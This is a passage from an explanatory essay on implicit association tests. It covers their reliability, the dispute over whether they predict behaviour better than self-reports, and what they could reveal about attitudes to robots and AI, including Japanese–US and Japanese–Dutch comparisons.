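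These labels are conventions. Greenwald and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the labels on their public website followed the psychologist Jacob Cohen's criteria for small, medium and large statistical effects. "Strong" therefore describes a difference in timing relative to how much the person's response times vary, and someone with a strong score may not feel strongly about robots. Researchers also apply the labels inconsistently. Diana and colleagues describe average scores of 0.26 to 0.32, from the robot test and a companion test with computer-generated avatars, as slight in their results and moderate in their abstract.

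A single test is also a poor guide to one person. *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues, 2021) reports that people's scores on two occasions correlate at only 0.50 on average. Scores in the robot test had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so if its reliability was typical, the standard error for one person was about 0.21 (0.3 × √(1 − 0.5)). The 95% range around a D of 0.40 would then run from about −0.02 to 0.82, or from no preference to a strong one. Averaging eight tests per person raised the reliability to 0.89 in one dataset. One test per person is usually enough to compare large groups, because the errors mostly cancel out.

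### Compared with what?

*Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998) introduced the IAT as a measure of "differential association". The test compares two categories and doesn't measure how people evaluate either one alone. For example, one person's warmth might be 5 out of 10 towards robots and 8 towards people, while another's is 2 and 5. If the test tracked warmth perfectly, both could get a D of 0.40, although the first is neutral about robots and the second dislikes them. Someone who doesn't like robots could even get a score that favours robots if they like people less.

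The comparison is also unfair if one category is harder to recognise. Greenwald and colleagues (2021) warn that a category can wrongly appear disliked when people are unfamiliar with it or find its pictures hard to sort. People have practised recognising human faces all their lives, while robots come in many shapes, so some of the apparent preference for humans could arise because human faces are easier to recognise.

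Critics also question whether a score of zero means no preference. Blanton, Jaccard and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a Meaningful Metric of Implicit Prejudice*, reanalysed studies of racial and ethnic bias and found that people whose behaviour was neutral tended to score above zero. They estimated that the true neutral point for tests on race was about half a standard deviation above zero. In reply, Greenwald and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 36 studies that tested a theory of how people's associations fit together. One of the theory's predictions should hold only if zero means no difference, and the neutral point estimated from the data was −0.005.

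The disagreement matters for modest scores like those in the robot test, because moving the zero point could turn a "slight" preference into no preference. If the neutral point for robots were also half a standard deviation too low, the average of about 0.27 would be corrected to about 0.11, which researchers usually interpret as no preference. Nobody has shown that this correction applies to robots.

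### Tests without a comparison category

Two other timed tasks measure attitudes to robots without comparing them with humans. In a single-category IAT, people sort good and bad words as before, but the only pictures are of robots, which share a key with good words in some blocks and with bad words in others. In affective priming, a picture of a robot flashes just before each word, and people judge only whether the word is positive or negative. If they like the robot, they should be quicker to recognise a positive word and slower to recognise a negative one. For example, if they took 600 milliseconds to classify positive words after seeing a robot and 640 to classify negative ones, that robot's score would be +40.

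Yamaguchi (2025), in *Item-level implicit affective measures reveal the uncanny valley of robot faces*, used both tasks to study the "uncanny valley". The roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people like robots more as the robots become more human-like, but that liking drops sharply, into this valley, when a robot looks almost human. Testing for the drop requires a score for each robot, whereas researchers had normally used these tasks to get one score for a whole category.

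In the first of three experiments, 207 people rated 99 robot faces on how human-like they looked and how "pleasant or creepy" it would be to interact with them, both on a scale from −100 to 100. Likability peaked at a human-likeness of about −60, fell to its lowest point at about 10 and then rose again. The likability ratings were very stable across samples, correlating at 0.88 with those from an earlier study of the same faces.

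Yamaguchi then used 50 of the faces in the timed tasks, with different participants. In the priming task, 61 people saw each face for 150 milliseconds, followed by a word such as "happy" or "agony" for 200 milliseconds. The dip appeared in both response times and errors, with a peak at a human-likeness of about −60 and a low point between 20 and 40. In the single-category IAT, which 54 people completed, the dip appeared in errors but not in response times.

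The timed results had roughly the same shape as the ratings, but the dip was much weaker in the priming task. A curve that could dip and rise again explained about 40% of the variance that a simpler curve left unexplained in the ratings, compared with 11–12% in the priming scores. The match is also between averages for each face, so it doesn't show that the people who call a face creepy are the ones who react badly to it in a timed task.

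The evidence from the single-category IAT is weaker still. The dip appeared in errors but not in response times, which researchers normally use as the main basis for an IAT score. Participants made mistakes on only about 2% of trials, and each person had four trials for each face under each key, so a face's score depended on roughly four or five mistakes under each key across the whole sample. Yamaguchi suggests that time pressure may have shifted the effect from speed to errors, but acknowledges doubts about the IAT's reliability and tentatively prefers affective priming.

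The priming result is still useful as a check on the ratings. A question that mentions creepiness may encourage people to find some faces creepy. The priming task never mentions creepiness, so the wording of the rating question is less likely to be the only cause of the uncanny valley.

Even without the human pictures, the test doesn't measure liking alone. After seeing robot faces, participants classified positive words an average of 11 milliseconds faster than negative ones. That could mean they liked robots, but people may recognise positive words faster whatever comes before them. Comparing one robot with another largely avoids this problem, because the same words followed every robot face.

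### What does the score reflect?

Researchers also disagree about the most ambitious claim made for these scores, that they reveal attitudes people don't know they have. MacDorman and colleagues object that nothing in the procedure ensures this, because someone who quickly pairs robots with bad words may know they dislike robots. *Why You Should Not Trust Your Project Implicit Feedback*, a blog post about the website where the public can take IATs, argues that after more than 20 years there is no evidence that the test can reveal attitudes people couldn't find by introspection.

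People can report some of what the IAT measures. In the 2003 data, D correlated at 0.78 with what people said about Bush and Gore, but only at 0.36 with what they said about race and 0.17 with what they said about age. A low correlation is hard to interpret because people may be unaware of an association, may be unwilling to admit it, or may know about it but hold a different opinion after thinking it over.

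Diana and colleagues also gave their participants the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS), a 14-item questionnaire on interacting with robots, the social influence of robots and emotions towards them. Its three parts had correlations with D of 0.23 to 0.31 in the Dutch sample and close to zero in the Japanese one. The correlations might be low even if everyone knew their attitudes and reported them honestly, because the questionnaire is only about robots, while D compares robots with humans.

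The history of the D score also fits poorly with the idea of a hidden attitude. Greenwald and colleagues chose the formula partly because it agreed with people's stated views better than the alternatives did. They argued that associations contribute to what people say, just as height contributes to weight, so a more precise measure of associations should correlate better with self-reports. That is reasonable, but agreement with self-reports would be a strange criterion for choosing a measure of attitudes that people can't report.

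The scores may also partly reflect associations people absorb from their culture without sharing them. In a study by MacDorman and colleagues, university staff rated people as more threatening than robots, but in a timed test they associated weapons more strongly with robots than with humans, with an average D of 0.20. Years of films like *The Terminator* could produce that result in someone who isn't afraid of real robots. This explanation is especially plausible for robots because many people have seen far more of them on screen than in person. An absorbed association might still influence a person's behaviour, whether or not they agree with it.

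To reduce this influence, a "personalised" version of the IAT labels the categories "I like" and "I don't like" instead of "pleasant" and "unpleasant". The new labels direct people to their own tastes, but a familiar image can still come to mind first.

Some of the score may reflect skill at the task. McFarland and Crouch found in 2002 that scores on tests of racism and self-esteem correlated with scores on seemingly unrelated tests and with how fast people responded, which would be surprising if each test measured only a specific attitude. But they had used raw differences in milliseconds. When Cai, Sriram and colleagues rescored the data with D in *The Implicit Association Test's D Measure Can Minimize a Cognitive Skill Confound*, the relationship with speed disappeared. People who have taken an IAT before still tend to score closer to zero, and a study that tests people before and after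 they meet a robot could easily mistake this practice effect for a change of attitude.

### Why "implicit" doesn't mean "unconscious" or "sincere"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "implicit". Greenwald and colleagues (2021) use it to describe indirect measures, while other psychologists use it to describe automatic mental processes. Neither meaning requires the attitude to be unconscious. A person can notice an automatic reaction, describe it accurately and predict how it will affect their score.

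A fast response is no more sincere than a slow one. MacDorman and colleagues warn against treating implicit measures as better evidence of what someone "really believes", because beliefs and associations are different. A patient might feel uneasy at the sight of a hospital robot and still want one to lift them out of bed because they have decided it is safer. Their considered view is as honest as their unease, and it is the one they would defend if challenged. A timed association therefore isn't enough to establish what someone values.

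Rules about how an AI should behave are also hard to represent in a timed task. Researchers have had some success with short sentences that people sort as true or false. They have also given an IAT with the labels "I want" and "I do not want" to people made thirsty by salty crackers. But in 2021, Greenwald and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet tried policies such as "legalize abortion" and "outlaw abortion" as the two categories, and they saw no obvious way to find examples that people could easily sort under each. A test that set "AI should correct users" against "AI should reassure users" would have the same problem.

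## Do implicit tests predict behaviour better than asking people?

An implicit test that predicts what people do could be useful even if nobody knows exactly what it measures. On most subjects, direct questions have predicted behaviour better than implicit tests. The exception in the early research was race, where people may not want to admit what they think, and researchers have argued about that exception ever since.

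A 2009 meta-analysis by Greenwald and colleagues pooled 122 reports on 14,900 people. The reports covered nine areas, which the University of Washington said included consumer preferences, politics, close relationships, and alcohol and drug use. Scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) had an average correlation of 0.274 with behaviour, judgments and physiological reactions. In the samples that also had self-reports, the self-reports had an average correlation of 0.361 with the same outcomes. These correlations mean that the IAT accounted for 7.5% of the variance in outcomes and self-reports accounted for 13%.

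Self-reports predicted behaviour less well on sensitive subjects. In 32 samples about behaviour between Black and White people, self-reports correlated with what people did at 0.117, while the IAT's correlation was 0.236. If that result were reliable, a timed test would get around people's reluctance to tell the truth.

### Which results should count?

Four years later, Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, put the correlation for Black–White tests at 0.148 and concluded that the IAT "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom". At that correlation, about 55% of people in the upper half on the test would also be in the upper half for discrimination, compared with 58% at 0.236 and 50% by chance.

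The two teams mostly used the same studies but counted different results from them. The 2009 team counted a correlation only if theory, or the researchers who ran the study, gave a reason to expect one. Oswald and colleagues counted any correlation with behaviour that arguably reflected discrimination, including some that the original researchers had never reported. In *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test Can Have Societally Large Effects* (2015), Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek worked out how much this mattered:

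| Correlations between IAT scores and behaviour | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Identical in both meta-analyses | 100 | 0.259 |
| In the 2013 analysis, but outside the 2009 rules | 52 | 0.025 |
| All 2013 results that fit the 2009 rules | 195 | 0.177 |
| The same, Black–White tests only | 131 | 0.204 |

Under the same rules, the two estimates for race are close, at 0.204 and 0.236. Much of the original gap came from 33 correlations between race IATs and how people treated or judged White people, with no Black person for comparison. These correlations averaged −0.02.

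Those 33 may still be relevant, because a race IAT score depends as much on how someone evaluates White people as on how they evaluate Black people. Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek admit that there is no strong theoretical reason to expect zero. Counting only expected results is also risky, because researchers sometimes decide what they expected after seeing the data. The higher estimate probably reflects how well the test predicts when it works as intended, and the lower one is a better guide for someone who has to pick an outcome in advance.

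*A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared four timed tests using data from more than 100,000 people and 250 outcomes. The single-category IAT, which leaves out the comparison group, predicted best. The other tests predicted less well because their scores also reflected associations with the group that doesn't face stigma. This helps explain the zeros, since a test that compares robots with humans could have the same weakness. How warmly someone feels about human faces may have little to do with how they treat a robot.

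A larger meta-analysis, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2019), covered 217 reports and 36,071 people and found a smaller average correlation. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack, a persistent critic of the test, gives it as 0.097 on the blog Replication Index. But the results varied enormously between studies. According to Brownstein, Madva and Gawronski, in *Understanding Implicit Bias*, the average was 0.37 in studies that used a standard IAT, a graded comparison of how people treated the two groups, and a behaviour that closely matched the attitude.

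Any measure of attitudes predicts behaviour better when the attitude closely matches the behaviour. Brownstein and colleagues note that attitudes to the environment in general are a poor guide to who recycles, whereas attitudes to recycling are a good one. They also argue that low average correlations are normal in psychology, such as the correlation of about 0.24 between school test scores and first-year university grades. Still, 0.37 is an average for a favourable subset of the data. It also depends partly on preferring the standard IAT to variants such as the single-category version, which did best in the 2023 comparison.

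### When a small correlation matters

Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek also argued that even a correlation of 0.148 is enough to matter across a society. They took figures on police stops in New York City and supposed that officers' IAT scores correlated at 0.148 with how much more often they stopped Black people than White people. If every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above, the gap would shrink by 9,976 stops a year, or 5.7% of all stops.

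Small differences also build up when the same person meets them repeatedly. Suppose members of one group have a 99% chance of getting past each of 25 hurdles, and members of another have a 98% chance. The correlation between group and success at any single hurdle is only 0.041, but about 78% of the first group will clear all 25 (0.99²⁵), compared with about 60% of the second (0.98²⁵).

The arithmetic is right, but the police example assumes that the attitude behind the score causes the stops. Officers with high scores might work in different neighbourhoods, or openly hold views that explain both the score and the stops. In either case, changing the implicit association would have little effect on the stops. Schimmack makes this objection. The philosopher Timothy Fuller accepts part of it in *Do Implicit Racial Biases Have Significant Discriminatory Effects?*, where he judges the correlations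 large enough to matter but says they don't establish that implicit biases cause the behaviour. Oswald's team replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (2015) that the scores explain at most a small fraction of discrimination, however one codes the studies.

Pollsters only need to know how groups differ, not what each person will do. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) note in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model* that random errors cancel out in group averages. Averaging doesn't remove errors that everyone shares, so even with a million participants, the average on an implicit test about robots would still include the advantage human faces get from being familiar.

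### How noise hides a relationship

Random error also makes the IAT look like a worse predictor of individual behaviour than the associations behind it may be. Suppose those associations correlate at 0.40 with behaviour, and the measures of both have a reliability of 0.50, which is about what the IAT achieves when people take it twice. The observed correlation will be 0.40 × √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.20, so the associations will appear to explain 4% of the variance in behaviour instead of 16%.

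A questionnaire with a reliability of 0.90 and the same true correlation with behaviour would have an observed correlation of about 0.27. It would seem to measure something more important than the IAT does, even though it is only less noisy.

Researchers can estimate the true correlation from the observed 0.148 by correcting for measurement error. If the IAT and the measure of behaviour both have a reliability of 0.50, the true correlation is about 0.30. If the behaviour measure's reliability is 0.80 and the IAT's is still 0.50, it is 0.23. These corrected figures are useful for testing theories about the mind, but they don't improve a forecast, because a developer has only the noisy IAT scores, which correlate with measured behaviour at 0.148.

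Correcting for a test's limited validity can also show that a reported correlation is implausibly high. In *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, Schimmack (2021) cites a study of 12 people in which race IAT scores correlated at 0.58 with activity in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion. He estimates that only 20% of the variance in race IAT scores is valid. Correcting for that gives 0.58 / √0.20, or 1.30, which is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. Either the test is much more valid than he estimates or, more likely with only 12 people, the 0.58 was due to chance.

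People's associations might themselves change, though the argument so far assumes they are fixed and the test measures them badly. Elder, Wilson and Calanchini (2023), in *Estimating the Reliability and Stability of Cognitive Processes*, analysed six datasets in which 2,036 people took a race IAT twice. Their models used the pattern of mistakes to separate how accurately people sorted from how strongly their associations biased them towards one key. Estimates of accuracy were fairly stable between sessions, but estimates of the associations were not. Elder and colleagues couldn't tell whether the associations had shifted with the situation or the models had estimated stable ones poorly. If associations do shift, even a perfectly precise test today would be a weak guide to people's associations next month.

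Part of the score does last. Schimmack reports data on more than 3,000 medical students who took a race IAT three times over six years. Scores from consecutive tests correlated at 0.37 and 0.40, and scores from the first and last tests at 0.40. If attitudes had been drifting, the longest gap should have produced the lowest correlation. The lasting part could be an attitude, but Elder and colleagues' results suggest that some of it may be skill at sorting.

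### Is there a separate attitude to measure?

Schimmack's larger complaint is that nobody has shown that the IAT measures anything beyond what people can already report. If implicit tests captured a hidden attitude, two of them should agree with each other better than either agrees with self-reports. In the data he cites, the IAT correlated less with a priming task than with self-ratings for race (0.24 versus 0.31), politics (0.38 versus 0.63) and self-esteem (0.02 versus 0.13). He concludes that the tests mostly measure the same attitudes as questions do, with more error.

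People also seem to know roughly what their results will be. *Do IAT Scores Explain Racial Gaps* (Jussim, Careem and colleagues, 2019) reports that people's predictions of their own IAT scores correlate with their actual scores at about 0.60 to 0.70. If so, a researcher who wants to know someone's gut reaction could try asking for it.

Defenders of the test have evidence too. Brownstein and colleagues cite a study of 24,015 people, with seven implicit and three explicit measures, in which a model with two kinds of attitude fitted better than a model with one. But the two sides have fitted different models to the same data and reached opposite conclusions. In Michelangelo Vianello and Yoav Bar-Anan's model of how people had voted, implicit political attitudes had a weight of 0.66 and explicit ones 0.10. In Schimmack's model, the weights were 0.11 and 0.71. Implicit and explicit attitudes correlated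 at about 0.9, so it was very hard to tell from the data which of them predicted how people had voted.

### The opponents run a study together

A sensible way to settle such an argument is an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree design a study together. Axt, Connor and colleagues published one in March 2026, *On the relationship between indirect measures of Black versus White racial attitudes*. Its 13 authors include Eric Uhlmann, who co-wrote the 2009 meta-analysis, and Gregory Mitchell and Philip Tetlock, who co-wrote the 2013 one.

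They tested 2,114 White Americans with four implicit measures, four self-report measures of racial attitudes, and four laboratory tasks in which people could treat Black and White people differently, for example when trusting a partner with money. The implicit measures were a standard race IAT, a single-category IAT with only Black faces, an evaluative priming task much like the one Yamaguchi used for robot faces, and the affect misattribution procedure, in which people judge an ambiguous symbol just after seeing a face.

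The researchers used structural equation modelling, which estimates what several measures have in common, called a factor, and treats the rest as error or as specific to one measure. This let them estimate how well an implicit factor and an explicit factor predicted a behavioural one, without unreliable scores making the relationships look weaker. They repeated the analysis using many defensible ways of handling the data.

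Implicit measures explained about 2.5% of the variance in behaviour beyond what self-reports explained, while self-reports explained about 45%. These figures are for race, the subject on which the 2009 results had favoured the IAT.

Both percentages refer only to the variance that the four tasks shared, which was small, so they don't show how well anyone could predict a particular act. If a task had 10% of its variance in common with the behavioural factor, for example, an explicit factor that explained 45% of the shared part would explain only 4.5% of the variance in that task, and the implicit factor would add 0.25%. The raw correlations are similarly low. According to Replication Index's *Willful Incompetence* (2025), the standard race IAT correlated with the four tasks at 0.03, 0.14, 0.05 and 0.11.

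Implicit measures predicted behaviour somewhat better among people with weaker executive function (the ability to control attention and impulses) and among those less motivated to control prejudice. Theories of automatic attitudes predict this, since these people should be less able or less inclined to override a first reaction. But Axt and colleagues call the support partial, and agree that the next step is to study organisations where people have to answer for their decisions.

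### Is the 2.5% real?

Critics had already reanalysed an earlier version of the study in December 2025. They dispute the 2.5% figure, but not that self-reports did far better.

In *Is the Implicit Association Test Too Big To Fail?*, another post on his blog, Schimmack argues that the implicit factor was little more than the two IATs. The priming task had a loading of 0.08 on the factor, and the affect misattribution procedure had a loading of 0.25. A loading is the correlation between a measure and a factor, so the factor accounted for less than 1% of the variance in the priming task (0.08² = 0.0064) and about 6% in the affect misattribution procedure. The two IATs are nearly identical sorting tasks, so people who are good at one will tend to be good at the other whatever they think about race.

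The published model assumed that the two IATs had nothing in common except the attitude. Schimmack tried a model in which all 12 measures, including the behavioural tasks, reflected a single attitude. It fitted poorly at first, but very well once he allowed three pairs of similar measures, including the two IATs, to share something besides that attitude. A common index of fit, on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.914 to 0.994.

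The good fit doesn't prove him right, because he picked the three pairs after seeing where the simpler model failed. Also, "something extra that the two IATs share" is statistically almost the same as an implicit factor that consists mainly of two IATs. The correlations between the tests can't show whether the IATs share a hidden attitude or a skill at sorting. Behaviour is better evidence, because if the IATs shared a hidden attitude that the affect misattribution procedure mostly failed to measure, they should predict discrimination better than the procedure does. But the procedure's correlations with the four tasks were 0.06, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.12, slightly higher than the race IAT's.

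Schimmack also estimated how closely implicit and explicit attitudes are related. The correlation was 0.41 in the published model, but rose to 0.74 (95% range 0.56 to 0.92) when he assumed that the race IAT and the affect misattribution procedure were equally valid. At 0.74, the two kinds of measure would overlap heavily, though the range stays below 1, which leaves some room for a difference between them.

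In *On the Predictive Power of Implicit Measures of Racial Attitudes*, the psychologist Tommaso Feraco (2025) simulated 1,000 people with one underlying attitude that influenced their behaviour. He included a fairly good explicit measure of the attitude and a worse implicit one, neither of which had any separate link to behaviour. When he used both to predict behaviour, both were statistically significant, with weights of 0.19 and 0.10, because each noisy measure captured some of the attitude that the other missed. A second questionnaire would have done the same, so an implicit test can improve a prediction of behaviour without being evidence of a second kind of attitude.

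Axt and colleagues had removed ordinary measurement error, which the simulation leaves in. But Feraco suspects that the implicit and explicit factors both imperfectly reflect one general attitude to race. He added this general factor to their model as a third predictor of behaviour. The explicit factor then had a weight of 0.60, the general factor 0.15 and the implicit factor 0.09, which was no longer significant. He concluded that the claim of incremental validity did not hold.

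That conclusion doesn't follow, because the model as he printed it is not identified, meaning that many different sets of weights fit the data equally well. When all the variables are standardised, there are only three correlations among the three original factors (implicit, explicit and behavioural). The model has five unknowns: how strongly the general attitude relates to the implicit and explicit factors, and how strongly each of the three attitude factors (general, implicit and explicit) predicts behaviour. Estimating all five requires two further assumptions, and the printed code contains neither.

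Suppose, as an invented example, that the implicit and explicit factors correlate at 0.40 with each other, and that the implicit factor correlates with behaviour at 0.44 and the explicit factor at 0.68. Two different sets of weights reproduce these correlations exactly. The first set is 0.20 for implicit attitudes, 0.60 for explicit ones and zero for the general attitude. The second is zero for implicit attitudes, 0.54 for explicit ones and 0.28 for the general attitude, if the general attitude relates to the implicit factor at 0.80 and to the explicit one at 0.50. Implicit attitudes matter only in the first set, but no amount of data on these three factors could show which set is right.

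Feraco reports that his model fits well, but this doesn't help because the model has no unique solution. He could give it one by assuming, for example, that the general attitude relates equally to both factors and that implicit attitudes have no direct effect on behaviour. The second assumption, though, is the conclusion he wanted to test. His reanalysis therefore doesn't refute the 2.5% figure, although his simulation does show why that figure is weak evidence for a separate implicit attitude.

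### From race to AI

Race is the subject where implicit tests have had the best chance of outperforming direct questions, because many people are ashamed of their prejudice or afraid of what others will think. Disliking AI carries much less stigma, so few people would hesitate to admit it to a researcher. British respondents in the survey on political outreach readily agreed that AI is dangerous. If people are more honest about AI than about race, the IAT loses its main advantage over direct questions but is still as noisy.

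The 2009 meta-analysis covered nine areas, none of which was technology. Consumer and political preferences are the nearest equivalents, as people are mostly willing to discuss both. Greenwald and colleagues found that IATs and self-reports each predict behaviour better when they agree, so an IAT on AI might well predict behaviour better than one on race. But using both measures adds less the more closely they agree.

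In the overall averages from 2009, the correlation was 0.361 for self-reports and 0.274 for IATs. At those values, a self-report alone explains 13.0% of the variance. Adding an IAT raises this to 17.3% if the two measures correlate at only 0.20 with each other, but to 13.5% if they correlate at 0.60, roughly as they did for politics in Schimmack's data.

People have some things to hide about AI. A student may not admit to having a chatbot write essays, and an employee may be reluctant to criticise a tool the boss has just bought. Someone who relies on a chatbot for company might deny it. These are mostly facts about what people do or want in a particular situation, and measuring how strongly they associate "AI" with "good" would be a very indirect way to learn them. Researchers can ask about them more directly with a list experiment, although the results are imprecise.

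Implicit tests might still help predict quick reactions, such as flinching at a robot or scrolling past an AI-written summary. Brownstein and colleagues describe early studies in which implicit measures better predicted spontaneous behaviour and explicit measures better predicted deliberate behaviour, though meta-analyses of the IAT have not generally confirmed this pattern. Deciding whether an assistant should correct a user's mistake about medicine is a deliberate judgment, so any advantage implicit tests have with quick reactions would not apply.

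Some researchers have proposed using implicit tests in opinion polls. In a study of Irish opinion, *Using Online Implicit Association Tests in Opinion Polling*, Smeaton, Lee and colleagues (2020) gave 25 people an implicit association test on their feelings about the United Kingdom. About two weeks later, the same people answered a questionnaire. The analysis used seven of its questions, including whether participants would go to see a visiting member of the royal family and how they felt when the UK left the EU. The researchers ranked participants on both measures, and the two rankings correlated at 0.195.

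Smeaton and colleagues then removed the four people whose rankings disagreed most, and adjusted the weights of the questions by hand until the correlation reached 0.714. More than two-thirds of the final weight went to whether people could name all of Prince William's children. Because the correlation was still well below 1, they concluded that some people had given socially desirable answers.

The trial can't support that conclusion. Dropping the people who disagree guarantees better agreement, and with only 21 left, tuning seven weights will improve it further by chance. More fundamentally, two noisy measures never agree perfectly. If the IAT has a reliability of 0.50 and the questionnaire 0.80, honest people whose associations match their opinions would produce a correlation of only about 0.63 (√(0.50 × 0.80)). The trial also had no outcome, such as a vote, that could show which measure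 was closer to the truth.

Brownstein and colleagues describe a German study in which people's stated attitudes to parties and their voting intentions each strongly predicted how they voted, and adding an IAT with a single target category improved both predictions. This is the most encouraging precedent for AI, because people will usually disclose their party preference. But the test supplemented good questions, and it concerned familiar parties that people could vote for. Many people have no settled view of what an AI should do.

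Timing the answers to a direct question may be more useful than an implicit test for a developer who wants to know which opinions are settled. In a study of the 1984 US presidential election that Brownstein and colleagues describe, attitudes to Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale explained 80% of the variance in voting among people who answered quickly, but 44% among those who answered slowly. An online survey could record response times for the question about correcting users at almost no cost. The researchers would have to allow for how fast each person generally reads and answers, or they would mistake slow readers for undecided people.

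## Do countries differ in their feelings about robots and AI, or only in their answers?

Many people believe that Japan loves robots, but its heavy use of them in industry doesn't necessarily show that. By 2000, Japan had ten times as many industrial robots per person as the United States. Japanese comics also made heroes of robots such as Astro Boy, whereas Hollywood made a robot the villain of *The Terminator*. Some writers add that Shinto, Japan's original religion, allows for spirits in objects. MacDorman and colleagues, who review these arguments, point out that Japan also had practical reasons for adopting robots, such as a shortage of workers. Companies can also install robots regardless of how their staff feel about them.

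Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, tested the belief by giving the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale (NARS) to 467 people from seven countries. People rate each of the 14 statements from 1 to 5, and a higher score means a more negative attitude. Six statements are about interacting with robots, such as "I would feel nervous operating a robot in front of other people". Five are about social influence, such as "I am concerned that robots would be a bad influence on children". The other three are about emotions, such as "I feel comforted being with robots that have emotions", which counts in reverse. (The wording is from *Negative Attitude toward Robots Scale (NARS)* (2025).)

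Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots, with an average of 1.49, compared with 1.75 for the Japanese. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese, contrary to popular belief, were concerned about the effect of robots on society and especially about the emotional side of dealing with them. Their figures only partly support this. The Japanese were significantly less negative on average than the Germans about robots' social influence. Japan had the most negative average on emotions, but the only significant difference between countries was between Japan and Germany, and it was borderline.

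The sample also makes the averages hard to interpret. About half the participants came from universities and the rest from online communities for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Aibo fans were more positive about robots, and they made up 60% of the Japanese sample but only 38% of the German one. The paper gives separate averages for fans and non-fans in a table that is mislabelled. However, reading its rows country by country and swapping its two columns reproduces the overall average for every country on every part of the scale. Corrected in this way, the figures for two parts of the scale are:

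| Country | Aibo fans | Social influence: everyone | Social influence: non-fans | Emotions: everyone | Emotions: non-fans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 55% | 2.83 | 2.71 | 2.60 | 3.23 |
| Germany | 38% | 2.94 | 3.25 | 2.49 | 2.49 |
| Japan | 60% | 2.63 | 3.17 | 2.84 | 3.09 |
| Mexico | 24% | 3.09 | 3.47 | 2.30 | 2.54 |
| Netherlands | 32% | 2.61 | 2.69 | 2.71 | 3.01 |
| UK | 50% | 2.71 | 3.06 | 2.62 | 3.02 |
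| US | 63% | 2.32 | 2.40 | 2.77 | 3.38 |

Without the Aibo fans, Japan is no longer the most negative country about robots and emotions, as the US and China both score higher. But the Japanese look much more worried than Americans about the effect of robots on society (3.17 versus 2.40). Among the fans, both countries average 2.27 on this measure. So whether Japan and the US differ depends on which Japanese and Americans one asks. Some of these groups are tiny, with only 22 American non-fans and 21 Mexicans in total.

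No group's answers support the idea that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots. But people may answer a questionnaire as they think someone from their country should. In earlier interviews, Japanese researchers often told MacDorman's team that Shinto explained Japan's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing that objects have spirits.

### Two universities, two timed tests

To get around such answers, MacDorman and colleagues emailed a random sample of academic staff at Indiana University and Osaka University, and 731 people completed at least part of the study. It had two IATs and a questionnaire. One IAT paired silhouettes of robots and humans with pleasant and unpleasant words, and the other paired them with pictures of weapons and harmless objects. Only 11 of the 237 Japanese participants were women, so the researchers compared the countries separately for each sex. The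 results for men were:

| Measure | Japan | US |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers robots to people (−3 to 3) | −1.76 | −2.23 |
| Warmth towards robots (−5 to 5) | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Robots more threatening than people (−3 to 3) | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| Safety of robots (−5 to 5) | 0.02 | −0.51 |
| Pleasantness IAT (negative favours humans) | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Weapons IAT (positive links robots with weapons) | 0.15 | 0.23 |

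The countries differed significantly on all four questions but not on the pleasantness IAT, where their averages were identical. This is good evidence that the two groups of men had very similar associations. *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes Toward Robots* (Vasudevan, 2008), the master's thesis behind the paper, gives figures that imply a standard deviation of about 0.27. With roughly 400 men, the 95% range for the difference between the countries is about −0.05 to 0.05.

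The weapons IAT did show a difference, so the countries differed in more than their answers. The gap of 0.08 is small. A randomly chosen American man would score higher than a randomly chosen Japanese man about 57% of the time. Age made more difference than nationality, with averages of 0.26 for older participants and 0.14 for younger ones. The national gap may also reflect knowledge rather than fear. MacDorman and colleagues note that the US has put more money into military robots and Japan into social ones, so Americans may link robots with weapons more quickly because of what they have read in the news.

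The questions have a problem too, because people's answers to them were inconsistent. American men rated robots as less safe than people (−0.51 versus 0.21), but when asked to compare the two directly, they said people were more threatening. The researchers had planned to combine the questions into one scale for preference and one for threat, but Cronbach's alpha was 0.04 for the preference scale and −0.88 for the threat scale. Alpha can be negative when items tend to correlate negatively, and many researchers won't use a scale with an alpha below 0.70.

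One likely reason is that "robot" meant different things to different people. Several Japanese researchers said they had thought of the machines in their laboratories. Someone might feel no warmth towards such a machine but still prefer it to people because it is fun to program. Participants who knew nothing about robots, perhaps imagining the ones in films, felt warmer towards them than those who knew something (1.53 versus 0.45). The national differences on single questions may be real, or people in different countries may have had different robots in mind.

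Comparing only the men removes the sex imbalance, but these men were all academics at two universities. The Japanese men had also had more contact with robots, scoring 11.8 on an index of robot-related experiences compared with 7.0 for the Americans. The results are weak evidence about Japanese women or anyone who doesn't work at a university.

### A difference in answers but not in associations?

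Diana and colleagues reported that Japanese people had more positive explicit attitudes to robots than Dutch people, but found no evidence of a difference in implicit attitudes. Both findings are weaker than they sound.

The researchers recruited 669 people and analysed data from 320. They excluded 210 of the 389 Japanese recruits for incomplete data, but only 60 of the 280 Dutch recruits. They lost another 56 Dutch recruits to a technical fault. If people who dropped out felt differently about robots from those who finished, the dropouts could have created a apparent difference between the countries or hidden a real one.

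In the study's first experiment, Dutch participants had an average NARS total of 43.6 and Japanese participants 38.0, on a scale from 14 to 70. But the Dutch were about six years younger on average. After the researchers adjusted for age and education, the p value for the difference was 0.051. A p value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p value is below 0.05. In the second experiment, where the average ages were similar, the p value was 0.086.

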